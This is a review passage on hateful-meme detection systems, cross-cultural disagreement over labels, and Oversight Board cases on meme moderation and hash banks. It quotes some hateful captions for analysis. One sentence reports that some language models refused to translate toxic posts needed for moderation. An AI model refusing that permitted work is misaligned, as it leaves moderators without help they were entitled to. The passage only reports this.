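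Mei and colleagues trained this system on HarMeme's Covid memes and tested it on Facebook's. Its AUROC was 0.600 when it looked up examples in HarMeme's training memes and 0.666 when it looked them up in Facebook's. The same change lowered the AUROC of plain Hate-CLIPper, which lacked the new training, from 0.558 to 0.544. More relevant examples therefore helped only the system whose embeddings had been improved by training. Its score of 0.666 was still far below the 0.867 it reached when it was also trained on Facebook's memes.

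### RA-HMD and its transfer results

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, applied the same idea to VLMs. Their system, RA-HMD, adds a small network that turns the VLM's internal representation of a meme into an embedding. Training has two stages:

1. The VLM learns to answer "benign" or "hateful", while a simple classifier learns to predict the same label from the embedding.
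2. The VLM stays fixed, and the small network and classifier train further with a contrastive loss like RGCL's.

The two stages together took about four hours on one consumer graphics card. RA-HMD can then give a verdict in words, through the added classifier, or by a vote of 20 neighbours. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2-VL-7B. "The other dataset" means HarMeme for the test on Facebook's memes, and Facebook's memes for the test on HarMeme.

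| Training and type of verdict | Tested on Facebook's memes | Tested on HarMeme |
|---|---|---|
| No meme training, prompt only | 0.719 | 0.648 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the other dataset | 0.711 | 0.630 |
| RA-HMD on the other dataset, added classifier | 0.595 | 0.579 |
| RA-HMD on the other dataset, verdict in words | 0.742 | 0.645 |
| No meme training, vote of neighbours | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| RA-HMD on the other dataset, vote of neighbours | 0.771 | 0.888 |
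| RA-HMD on the test dataset's own training memes | 0.911 | 0.932 |

On Facebook's memes, the vote among looked-up neighbours beats the added classifier by 0.176, but it beats the same model's written verdict by only 0.029.

On HarMeme, the vote beats both alternatives by more than 0.24, probably in part because the neighbours' labels follow HarMeme's own rule, which is broader than the rule a model learns from Facebook's memes.

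Relying on neighbours can also reproduce shortcuts in the data. In HarMeme, for example, the neighbours of a Donald Trump meme will mostly be harmful, which helps the overall score but makes harmless memes of Trump more likely to be misclassified. Facebook's benign confounders make such patterns less useful, which may be another reason why the vote helps less there.

These tests also don't show how well the detectors would work on a platform without labels, because the store contained the labelled training memes of the dataset under test (8,500 for Facebook's benchmark and 3,013 for HarMeme). Training on those memes instead gave a higher AUROC on both datasets. The store's advantage is that people can update it quickly and with few resources.

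A small store may not be enough. The store for MultiOFF, the set of offensive memes, held only 445 examples. Using it, RA-HMD trained on Facebook's memes labelled 63.8 percent of the MultiOFF test memes correctly. The untrained model with a prompt scored 63.4 percent, and flagging everything scored 61 percent. MultiOFF is a hard dataset, though, and RA-HMD scored only 71.1 percent even when trained on it.

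### RepMD's graph of how people design harmful memes

Both RGCL and RA-HMD look for memes with similar embeddings. *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for memes that make their point in a similar way. One example is attributing a general fact or fault to a particular group. Different memes can use this same technique with different groups and pictures.

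Their system, RepMD, stores such methods in a graph modelled on attack trees, which security engineers use to map the steps an attacker could take towards a goal. It builds and uses the graph as follows:

1. Five VLMs judge a set of older, labelled memes. RepMD keeps the harmful ones that at least three of the models miss.
2. A larger VLM suggests why the models failed. It then works out how someone may have designed the meme, by considering why they chose each element and whether a replacement would be harmless.
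3. RepMD links the steps with "and", "or" and "not", connects them to the designer's apparent goal and sorts them by subject, such as gender or religion. An algorithm removes steps that largely repeat others.
4. For a new meme, RepMD retrieves related steps. The VLM uses them to write guidance for itself and then gives a verdict.

An invented meme pairs a wedding photograph with the caption "My new dishwasher has arrived". The caption would be harmless if a delivery van replaced the bride, so the insult comes from presenting a woman as the appliance. Recognising this could help a model detect a joke that presents a different group as a different machine.

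RepMD does not retrain the VLM, so it works with commercial models such as GPT-4o. However, it relies on a model to infer the designer's intentions, and these inferences can be plausible but wrong.

### Moving to another type of meme

Jiang and colleagues first tested RepMD on five types of meme from GOAT-Bench, a public benchmark: racism, misogyny, offensiveness, sarcasm and toxicity. In one condition, each detector's older examples were of the same type as the test memes. In the other, they came from the remaining four types.

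RA-HMD's reported average F1 fell from 0.729 to 0.550 when the examples were of other types, though the five published scores average 0.530. RepMD lost about 0.02 with each of the four VLMs tested. Its F1 fell from 0.829 to 0.809 with GPT-4o, the best of the four, and from 0.813 to 0.794 with ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro.

Part of RepMD's stability comes from the VLMs it uses. Without older memes, the four models already averaged an F1 of about 0.69. Guidance from the same type of meme added about 0.10, and guidance from other types added about 0.08. Most of the benefit therefore carried over to other types, but RepMD's F1 also had less room to fall than that of a detector that depends heavily on its examples.

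An experiment with GPT-4o gives better evidence for the graph itself. With examples from other types, the full system was 80.0 percent accurate. Accuracy fell to 77.1 percent when the system retrieved examples by image similarity instead of through the graph, and to 70.9 percent when GPT-4o wrote the design steps without retrieving anything. Lookup clearly helped, and the graph added about three points over image similarity.

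The labelling rule probably changes with the type of meme, since a sarcastic meme need not attack a group. RA-HMD's drop in performance may therefore be partly due to concept shift, as in the tests between HarMeme and Facebook's benchmark.

### Examples from the previous quarter

Swapping datasets or types only approximates the passage of time. To test the effect of time directly, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 memes posted on Twitter in 2025, 500 from each quarter, and had three experienced annotators label them. In each quarter, 400 memes served as examples and 100 as test memes. The detectors used examples either from the same quarter as the test memes or from the previous one. Using the previous quarter's examples is closer to practice, because a platform has to judge new memes before it has labels for them.

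Each cell gives F1 and accuracy.

| Detector | Examples | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-HMD | Same quarter | 0.459, 44.9% | 0.527, 51.5% | 0.564, 55.2% |
| RA-HMD | Previous quarter | 0.317, 31.2% | 0.402, 40.0% | 0.453, 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.513, 50% | 0.563, 55% | 0.674, 65% |
| GPT-4o with RepMD | Same quarter | 0.602, 60% | 0.630, 66% | 0.835, 80% |
| GPT-4o with RepMD | Previous quarter | 0.674, 65% | 0.616, 65% | 0.824, 78% |
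| Doubao-Pro | None | 0.674, 65% | 0.662, 65% | 0.674, 65% |
| Doubao-Pro with RepMD | Same quarter | 0.824, 80% | 0.824, 80% | 0.867, 85% |
| Doubao-Pro with RepMD | Previous quarter | 0.824, 80% | 0.824, 80% | 0.867, 85% |

RA-HMD appears to lose 11 to 14 points of F1 when its examples are one quarter old, and RepMD almost none. There are several reasons to be cautious about both results.

With only 100 test memes a quarter, the scores are imprecise. The 95 percent margin of error for an accuracy of 45 percent is

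1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) = 0.098

or about 10 percentage points either way. The margin for a difference between two such scores is about 13 to 14 points if one treats them as separate samples. RA-HMD's accuracy fell by 13.7, 11.5 and 11.1 points, so no single quarter provides strong evidence of a decline. Over all three quarters, the average fall is 12 points with a margin of about 8. The fall is therefore unlikely to be chance alone, but it could be anywhere from 4 to 20 points. (If both conditions used the same test memes, the margins are probably somewhat narrower.)

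More seriously, RA-HMD did no better than guessing even with examples from the same quarter. With examples from the previous quarter, its accuracy in April to June was 31 percent on a task with two possible answers. Someone guessing by coin toss would score that low about once in 10,000 attempts.

If 54 of the 100 memes were harmful, the same share as in the study's whole dataset, and the published F1 is for harmful memes, then RA-HMD must have flagged about 16 of the 54 harmful memes and 31 of the 46 harmless ones. Old examples might make a detector useless, but it is hard to see why they would make it flag harmless memes at about twice the rate of harmful ones. A fault in the set-up, such as reversed labels, or a very different mix of memes in that quarter seems at least as likely a cause as old examples.

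Jiang and colleagues ran RA-HMD themselves to compare it with their own method. Researchers usually know their own system better and spend more time tuning it, so a baseline can do badly for reasons unrelated to its design. The small number of examples may also have hurt RA-HMD, which gained little from the 445 memes in MultiOFF's store.

RepMD's results have oddities too. Doubao-Pro has exactly the same F1 and accuracy in both conditions in all three quarters. The guidance raised the model's accuracy by 15 to 20 points, so one would expect guidance from different memes to change at least a few verdicts. The study also reports a p-value of 0.020 for the difference between the two conditions with this model, although the published scores are identical. The table may contain an error.

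The GPT-4o results are more believable. The model's average accuracy over the three quarters was 56.7 percent without RepMD and 69.3 percent with guidance from the previous quarter. That gain of almost 13 points is larger than its margin of error of about 8 points. Guidance from the same quarter gave 68.7 percent, so the age of the examples made no measurable difference. However, the test used so few memes that it could have missed a loss of several points.

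Jiang and colleagues attribute this stability to online communities that keep reusing the same methods. Minecraft players, for example, show violence with objects from the game instead of ordinary weapons. The researchers attributed only 5 percent of RepMD's errors to entirely new designs, compared with 60 percent to very simple visual features, such as blocks that stand for people, and 35 percent to model guesses that did not follow the guidance. A gap of one quarter gives communities little time to invent new methods, so the share of errors from new designs could grow if nobody updated the graph for a year or two.

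### Adapting without labels

All the systems above need labelled examples, which take time to produce. *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (Lang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ALARM, a system that adapts using unlabelled memes. It assumes that a new topic produces some openly hateful memes as well as subtle ones, and that a VLM can learn from the obvious cases.

ALARM first uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B to classify each meme as harmful or harmless, and records the probability that the model assigns to its answer. It keeps the 20 percent of memes with the highest probabilities and treats those answers as correct labels. It then pairs each meme labelled harmful with the most similar one labelled harmless, and uses the model to describe how they differ. From these descriptions, the model compiles up to 15 written rules, for example that harmful memes often link a group to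 negative traits. ALARM includes these rules in the prompt for the remaining memes.

On Facebook's memes, ALARM's accuracy was 75.8 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for the same VLM with 50 labelled examples. On MAMI the figures were 81.3 and 78.7 percent, and on ToxiCN, a dataset of Chinese memes, 79.2 and 74.1 percent. Lang and colleagues also report that ALARM beat seven methods trained on full sets of labels, but they did not compare it with RA-HMD, which reached 82.1 percent on a different set of Facebook test memes.

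The method depends on the VLM being right when it is confident. Lang and colleagues found that the VLM's accuracy rose with its confidence on both Facebook's memes and MAMI. When they picked the "easy" memes at random instead of by confidence, ALARM's accuracy on Facebook's memes fell to 70.8 percent, no better than the VLM with labelled examples.

A VLM's confidence is a less reliable sign that its label is correct when the meaning of an image has changed. If extremists adopt an everyday object as a code, a VLM that hasn't learned the code may label a picture of the object harmless with high confidence. ALARM would then treat that wrong label as correct and could generate a rule that makes the error more common. ALARM is better suited to covariate shift, where new memes express familiar kinds of hostility and some do so openly.

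Lang and colleagues tested ALARM on "unseen" memes from Facebook's benchmark and MAMI. For each dataset, two rival methods received labelled memes from the other, while ALARM received the test memes themselves without labels. ALARM did best, which suggests that unlabelled memes from the target dataset can be more useful than labelled memes from a different one. But both datasets were public years before the VLM's release, so the experiment doesn't show how well ALARM handles memes that appeared after the VLM was trained.

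### What people still have to supply

RGCL and RA-HMD need people to label memes from the new setting. Mei and colleagues recommend examining the labelling guidelines and possible annotator bias before using a store, and keeping humans involved in moderation. A mislabelled meme in the store can affect how every new meme that resembles it is classified.

RepMD needs labels for older memes because it builds its graph from harmful memes that VLMs missed, and those misses can't be identified without labels. Its written guidance may save moderators time. In a trial with six people and ten memes, the guidance cut the time needed to work out why a meme was harmful by 15 to 30 seconds.

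ALARM adapts without labels, but its prompt for judging memes doesn't define "harmful". A platform with its own policy would have to write that policy into the prompt. It would also need labelled samples of recent memes to check whether the model's confident answers were still right.

Annotators may disagree about those labels, especially across cultures. Mei and colleagues suggest keeping a separate store for each cultural setting, which would let one detector apply different standards without retraining. The platform would still have to decide whose labels to use in each store.

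## The same meme judged in different countries and languages

Storing separate labels for each culture makes sense only if people in different cultures label the same memes differently. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) tested this in *Multi3Hate* with 300 memes, each in five parallel versions with the same picture and a caption in English, German, Spanish, Hindi or Mandarin. Annotators from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judged whether each meme was hateful, which gave every meme one label per country.

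### How often countries agree

On average, two countries gave the same label to 74 percent of the memes. The United States and India agreed least, on 67 percent.

Nationality explains only part of the disagreement. When Bui and colleagues grouped annotators at random rather than by country, the groups agreed on 79 percent of the memes. Individual differences would therefore probably account for about 21 of the 26 percentage points of disagreement. Nationality adds roughly 5 points on average, and 12 between the United States and India. These estimates are rough because the random groups mix nationalities and so contain some cultural disagreement themselves. Comparing two groups from the same country would give a better baseline.

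Judgements differ between countries even when nothing is translated, so translation is not the main cause either. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) had people in five English-speaking countries label the same English posts. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2 percent of the posts, and those from the two countries furthest apart differed on 26 percent. They attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of sarcasm and to annotators' own views on divisive topics.

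Some annotators may also misunderstand the meme. In *MemeBridge*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 63 Chinese participants a multiple-choice test on the meaning of 621 American memes, and they picked the right explanation 58.8 percent of the time. American participants had predicted how foreigners would misread each meme, but were often wrong. Only 27 of the memes were labelled offensive, so the result may not carry over to hateful ones. But it suggests that an annotator could call a foreign meme harmless because they don't recognise a reference. Explaining the meme would fix that, but not a real difference in standards. The memes in Multi3Hate came from English-language sources, so its figures probably reflect both misunderstandings and different standards.

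Bui and colleagues also prompted five VLMs to label the memes. The models' answers matched the American labels best, even when the meme and the prompt were in another country's language. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where language models were more accurate when scored against labels from countries such as the United States and Britain.

### The highest score one classifier can reach

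When countries disagree about whether a meme is harmful, a classifier that gives the meme a single answer must be wrong in at least one of them. For example, if two countries label the same 100 memes and disagree on 25, the classifier will be wrong about each of those 25 in at least one country.

| | Hateful in B | Harmless in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful in A | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Harmless in A | 20 | 45 | 65 |
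| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The classifier can be right in both countries on 75 memes and in only one country on the other 25. Its average accuracy across the two countries is therefore at most (100 + 75) / 2 = 87.5 percent. In general, the limit is 1 − d/2, where d is the share of memes on which the two countries disagree. For the United States and India, it is 83.5 percent.

A classifier that reproduces A's labels perfectly has an F1 of 1 in A. In B its precision is 30/35, its recall is 30/50 and its F1 is 0.71. The memes are the same and only the labels differ, so the whole drop in F1 is due to concept shift.

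An overall accuracy score can hide this. If 80 percent of a platform's users live in A, the classifier's average accuracy across users is 95 percent, even though it leaves up 40 percent of the memes that people in B consider hateful.

The same reasoning applies to the five countries in Multi3Hate. The best single answer for each meme is the one that most countries chose. If the countries split four to one, that answer is wrong in one of the five, and 4 of the 10 possible pairs of countries disagree. If they split three to two, it is wrong in two of the five, and 6 of the 10 pairs disagree. Since pairs disagreed on 26 percent of the memes on average, the highest possible accuracy is

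- 1 − 0.26 × (0.2 / 0.4) = 0.87 if every split was four to one
- 1 − 0.26 × (0.4 / 0.6) = 0.83 if every split was three to two

With a mixture of the two, the limit lies somewhere in between.

A better model cannot exceed this limit if it still gives one answer per meme. Adding the viewer's country as an input raises the limit, because the model can then judge the same meme differently for each country.

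The gain from local labels was small. When Bui and colleagues trained models on each country's labels, the local model beat the best foreign-trained one by only 0.1 to 1.4 points, which could be chance with 300 memes. The comparison also puts the local model at a disadvantage, because it is measured against the best of several foreign-trained models. But 300 memes may be too few for a model to learn how one country's judgements differ from another's.

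### Memes from six languages

Translated memes cannot test whether a model understands local jokes and symbols, so *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses six existing datasets that it describes as locally created.

| Language | Memes | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3,061 | 13.0% |
| Bengali | 6,852 | 37.3% |
| English (Facebook's benchmark) | 5,029 | 36.0% |
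| German | 179 | 58.1% |
| Italian | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Spanish | 2,263 | 17.1% |

These datasets differ in more than culture. Each has its own labelling rule, and the Spanish one has a third label, "inappropriate content", for another 21 percent of its memes. The share of hateful memes also differs, which affects macro-F1. A detector that catches 70 percent of hateful memes and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones would have a macro-F1 of 0.66 at the Arabic dataset's share of hateful memes and 0.74 at the German dataset's share. A gap of that size between two languages is therefore not evidence of cultural bias.

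The German scores are especially uncertain. The published error rates are consistent with a test set of 19 memes, 11 of them hateful. In a set that small, one meme can change macro-F1 by 7 points. Wang and colleagues also cite Multi3Hate as the source of the German set, so those memes may be translations from English.

Wang and colleagues compared seven general VLMs with two kinds of specialised detector, each trained on one language at a time. The general models did better on average across languages. PromptHate, a specialised detector, sometimes did well on languages related to the one it was trained on, such as Italian after training on Spanish memes, but did much worse than the general models on distant languages. Shared vocabulary and cultural references may explain its results on related languages, but so could similar labelling rules.

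### Prompts in English or the local language

Wang and colleagues gave each VLM its instructions either in English or in the language of the memes. They also tried adding one example per label, chosen by native speakers as typical of their meme culture. The table gives the average score across the six languages.

| Model | English prompt | Native prompt | English prompt with examples | Native prompt with examples |
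|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.667 | 0.671 | 0.666 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.651 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.523 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 0.483 | 0.287 | 0.435 | 0.528 |
| CogVLM2, English version | 0.481 | 0.302 | 0.534 | 0.524 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.593 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that native prompts significantly improve detection, but when the prompts included no examples, native prompts lowered the average score of five of the seven models and barely changed Gemini's. Only InstructBLIP clearly gained, and it started from 0.31, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing randomly between two labels.

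With native-language prompts and no examples, the two CogVLM2 models seem not to have classified the memes. They have identical scores, to four decimal places, on the Arabic, Bengali, German and Italian memes, and on the last three those scores are almost exactly what flagging every meme would give. The models most likely could not follow instructions in those languages, a problem that has little to do with how well they understand the culture.

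GPT-4o mini's drop comes mostly from Arabic memes, where its score fell from 0.66 with an English prompt to 0.32 with an Arabic one. With the Arabic prompt, the share of harmless memes it wrongly flagged rose from 22 to 57 percent, while the share of hateful memes it missed fell from 14 to 7 percent. These error rates imply a score above 0.4 for the Arabic prompt, so the published drop may be too large. Wang and colleagues suggest that an Arabic prompt makes the model react to single aggressive words because its safety training was mostly in English. That would fit the false alarms, but they did not test it separately.

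When the Arabic prompt included examples, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged only 10 percent of the harmless Arabic memes but missed 36 percent of the hateful ones. The examples made the model flag memes less often, and its macro-F1 rose to 0.72.

All seven models did better with a native prompt and examples than with a native prompt alone. The examples may have provided information about the local culture, or just shown what an answer should look like and how readily to flag a meme. Testing the models with examples from a different country would help distinguish between these explanations.

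### Translating the caption first

Platforms can also translate a meme's text into English and run an English detector. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this by translating each caption with Google Translate, into English and the other languages, while leaving the image unchanged. They report that every VLM did worse on the translated captions than on the originals.

One of their examples is an Arabic meme about a couple's argument, with a caption that translates literally as "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers understand it as an exaggerated complaint, close to "you've put me off dating". The English version combines "hate" with a protected group, and the model flags it. Translation can also make a model miss a harmful meme, for example when hostile sarcasm in Bengali becomes a bland statement in English.

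Meaning lost in translation probably doesn't fully explain the drop in the models' scores. Native speakers rated how well translations preserved meaning on a scale up to 4. Translations from Spanish into English scored 2.89 and those from German 4.00, yet Wang and colleagues found a drop for every language. The words inside the image stayed in the original language, so they no longer matched the translated caption. That mismatch could lower the models' scores even when the translation is good.

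Researchers at Meta got a more favourable result for translation on text without images. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares translating text into English before classifying it with using toxicity classifiers that work in the original language but were trained on other kinds of data. The best translation system had a higher AUROC in 13 of 16 languages. It also beat classifiers trained on matching data in three of the seven languages that had one. The comparison favoured translation, because the researchers could choose the best of many combinations of translator and classifier. When they used the same classifier with and without translation, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

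Meta's researchers compared translation with fairly small classifiers that often handled the original language badly, whereas Wang and colleagues compared it with VLMs that could already read most of the captions. Translating first is therefore most useful where no model reads the language well. But Meta's researchers also found that translation helped less in languages with little text online, where the translations tend to be worse. Some language models also refused to translate toxic posts, which are the ones a moderation system needs to find.

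### Arabic memes under Facebook's definition

Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *AHA-MEMES*, applied a definition of hate based on the one in Facebook's benchmark to memes from a different culture. They collected 5,000 Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter. Three trained native speakers labelled the memes, using guidelines in Arabic and English.

Their kappa was 0.91. With 37 percent of the memes hateful, that means two annotators agreed on about 96 percent of all the memes, far more than the 74 percent agreement between countries in Multi3Hate. People can evidently apply a rule written elsewhere consistently if they get detailed guidelines and several rounds of training. But the three annotators were trained together, so their agreement doesn't show whether Arabic speakers in general would accept their labels.

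VLMs without training on these memes missed most of the hateful ones.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on Arabic memes | 0.768 | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompt with five similar examples | 0.708 | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompt only | 0.643 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt only | 0.711 | 46% |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 0.628 | 28% |
| MARBERTv2, Arabic text only, fine-tuned | 0.709 | 60% |

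Without access to the pictures, MARBERTv2, a small language model pre-trained on Arabic, caught about twice as many hateful memes as GPT-5, but also raised more false alarms. A single example in the prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 0.58 or less, while five similar examples raised it. Wang and colleagues' gains from one example per label may therefore not hold for every model or choice of example.

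The language of the prompt made little difference when Kmainasi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain its reasoning before answering. Its macro-F1 was 0.709 with reasoning in English and 0.726 in Arabic. In the errors they examined, Gemini had read the dialect and recognised the meme's template correctly but mistook implied attacks on women or religious groups for humour.

The labels follow Facebook's definition, so a different local rule cannot explain these misses. The models had the definition and could read the memes but did not recognise some of the attacks. Fine-tuning on 3,500 local memes more than doubled the share of attacks that Qwen detected.

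### One rule, local rules or a record of disagreement

A single global rule is simpler for a platform whose memes cross borders, because it treats the same meme the same way everywhere. It can also protect a minority in a country where most people are prejudiced against them. If most annotators there see nothing wrong with a slur, a rule based on their view would leave the meme up.

*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) examines online hate in three languages in Singapore and finds that the targets differ sharply between language groups, while the ways of presenting them as a threat hardly differ. One definition of hate could cover all three groups, but the people or models applying it would need to know whom each group attacks. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) takes a similar approach to tweets, using one coding scheme based on the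 platform's policy and three annotators for each combination of language and country.

*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) interviewed moderation professionals, who wanted consistency but doubted that anyone could write policies that work worldwide. It also found that Western views dominate the existing policies. According to *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), the underlying assumption is that harm has one common boundary. The Multi3Hate results are evidence against that assumption, at least when annotators rely on their own judgement.

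Local rules avoid imposing one country's standard on another. *Community by Design* (2025) argues for letting communities set their own norms while the platform handles serious violations of the law. Each decision then matters less because it applies to fewer people. Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, already works roughly this way. But *Federating Governance* (2026) points out that local rules do not solve the problem of scale, and that users who belong to several communities bring conflicting norms with them. A platform with national rules would also have to decide which country's rules apply to a meme posted in India and seen in the United States.

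Judgements also differ within a country. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that members of the same community disagree about reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use. Labelling by majority vote hides this disagreement. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), three attempts to correct for this after labelling failed to improve accuracy on contested posts. The paper concludes that the affected groups need to be represented among the annotators from the start.

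A third option is to keep the disagreement in the labels and train the model to predict it. Suppose equal numbers of annotators from India and the United States label two memes, and half of all annotators call each meme hateful. Annotators in both countries are evenly split on the first meme, but nearly all the Indian annotators and almost none of the American ones call the second hateful. Both memes would get the same overall score of 0.5. With a separate score for each country, the platform could send the first meme to a human reviewer and restrict the second only in India.

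The platform still has to choose a threshold for each country, and it needs many more labels. If two of three annotators call a meme hateful, the share of people in their country who would agree could be anywhere from about 10 to 99 percent.

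## The same image in a different post

A meme can also change meaning from one post to the next within a single country. A man who jokingly posts the wedding photograph captioned "My new dishwasher has arrived" is mocking women, while a woman who posts it with the words "My manager sent this to the whole team" is objecting to the mockery. A classifier that receives only the image has to give both posts the same label.

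Most meme datasets omit the post in which a meme appeared, so a classifier has to judge the meme without it. *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists six datasets for detecting hateful memes, including Facebook's, MAMI and HarMeme, and none of them includes the text of the post or the comments. The finished memes in Facebook's dataset never had either, because annotators composed them for the benchmark. The table uses the dishwasher meme to show what information is lost.

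| What the dataset leaves out | Judgement that depends on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The poster's own words | Condemnation | "My manager sent this to the whole team." |
| Earlier comments | Irony | A bride posts it after her husband promises to do all the washing-up. |
| The account | Reclaimed insults | A women's darts team calls itself The Dishwashers. |
| The page | News reporting | A newspaper illustrates an article about sexism at work. |
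| The recipient and the number of posts | Targeted harassment | A man posts it under a colleague's wedding photos every day. |

Harassment differs from the other four because the context of the post makes the meme more harmful. A meme that breaks no rule by itself can be part of a campaign against one person.

### One meme wrongly removed and one wrongly left up

The Oversight Board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, but its wider recommendations are not. The Board chooses its cases, so they can show how errors happen but not how often.

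In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of the "two buttons" meme, a cartoon of a sweating figure choosing between two red buttons. A Turkish flag replaced the figure's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Facebook removed the meme because the second button's text calls an ethnic group terrorists.

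The Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision reversed the removal. Facebook allows people to repeat hate speech in order to condemn it, and most Board members thought the user was doing so. People normally use this format to expose a contradiction, here between denying a genocide and justifying it. A minority thought the user might agree with the two statements.

The majority relied mostly on the image and on general knowledge, such as how the format works and what the Turkish government says about the genocide. Their only evidence from the rest of the post was a "thinking face" emoji, which people often use sarcastically. A classifier that could interpret the format could have reached the same conclusion from the image alone. More context from the post might not have settled the matter, since the minority had seen the whole post and still found it unclear.

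The context of the post mattered more in the Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) decision. In September 2020, an Instagram user posted a meme of Squidward, from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, presenting false "fun facts" about the Holocaust. Users reported it six times. Meta's automated systems handled four of the reports, either finding no violation or closing them under a pandemic policy meant to reduce human reviewers' work. Human reviewers looked at the other two and left the post up.

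Meta banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, about a month after the meme appeared. According to Meta, the post was acceptable before then, which would make this a concept shift caused by a new rule. The Board disagreed because an older rule already banned mocking the victims of hate crimes. By the second human review, in May 2023, the post clearly broke the new rule as well.

After Meta finally removed the meme, the poster told the Board that it was a parody of far-right beliefs. The Board found that it had none of the exaggeration typical of satire. The hashtags seemed intended to attract more viewers, and the poster had told critics in the comments that the claims were "real history". A classifier that checks images only at upload could not have used those comments, which came later, but it would not have needed them to find the false claims in the image.

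### How a matching bank spreads one mistake

Platforms often need to judge the same image many times. Hash matching lets them reuse an earlier decision. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision describes how Meta does this:

1. Human reviewers decide that an image breaks a rule. For some banks, including the one in this case, two reviewers must agree.
2. Software stores the image's hash, or fingerprint, in a bank for that rule.
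3. The system compares the hashes of other images with the bank. It can check new uploads, images already on the platform, or both.
4. When it finds a match, it does whatever Meta has set that bank to do, such as deleting the image or adding a warning screen.

The hash comes from the image alone, so the words around it cannot affect the match.

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. The cartoon broke none of Meta's rules, but reviewers mistakenly added it to a bank of images related to criminal organisations. In January 2022, Meta's system removed the post along with other copies of the cartoon.

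Users appealed against 215 of these removals, and 210 of the appeals (98 percent) succeeded. Meta nevertheless left the cartoon in the bank. The removals and successful appeals had triggered an alert to its engineers, but nobody had acted on it a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals, so we don't know what share of the affected users appealed.

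All these appeals concerned one image, so the 98 percent is not an error rate for Meta's banks in general. Every removal of the cartoon was wrong. In the five failed appeals, which presumably include the one that reached the Board, reviewers repeated the original mistake.

The cartoon was acceptable in any ordinary post, so missing context was not the main problem here. But the same system could wrongly delete posts by ignoring context when an image does belong in a bank. For example, if reviewers add an extremist group's badge, automatic deletion also removes it from news reports and posts that condemn the group.

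A bank changes the pattern of errors. Suppose 10,000 people post the same harmless image, and each review has a 5 percent chance of going wrong. Reviewing every post separately would cause about 500 wrong removals. If a single review decides whether the image enters a bank, there is a 5 percent chance of 10,000 wrong removals, which also averages 500. If two reviewers must agree to add the image and their errors are independent, the chance falls to 0.25 percent and the average to 25.

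A bank can therefore reduce the average number of errors while making each one much larger. A second reviewer probably helps less in practice, because two people with the same guidelines and gaps in their knowledge will often make the same mistake.

Successful appeals are an easy way to find such mistakes. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine banked images when users often win appeals against their removal, and Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* lists this as "implementing in part". Mistakes could also spread between companies. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022), a US digital rights group, noted in a comment on the case that Meta takes part in a hash database shared through an industry forum on terrorism.

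### How often people change a label

To measure how context affects people's judgments of text, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of crowdworkers label 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not, where toxic meant rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, nine of which were labelled toxic only by the group that saw the context.

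Three larger studies followed. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021), annotators saw the earlier tweets in a thread. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) and *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022), annotators saw the previous comment.

| Study | Posts | Labels that changed | Usual direction |
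|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | Towards toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 13% | Towards not abusive |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 online comments | 5.3% | Towards not toxic |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments | 38.3% | Mixed |

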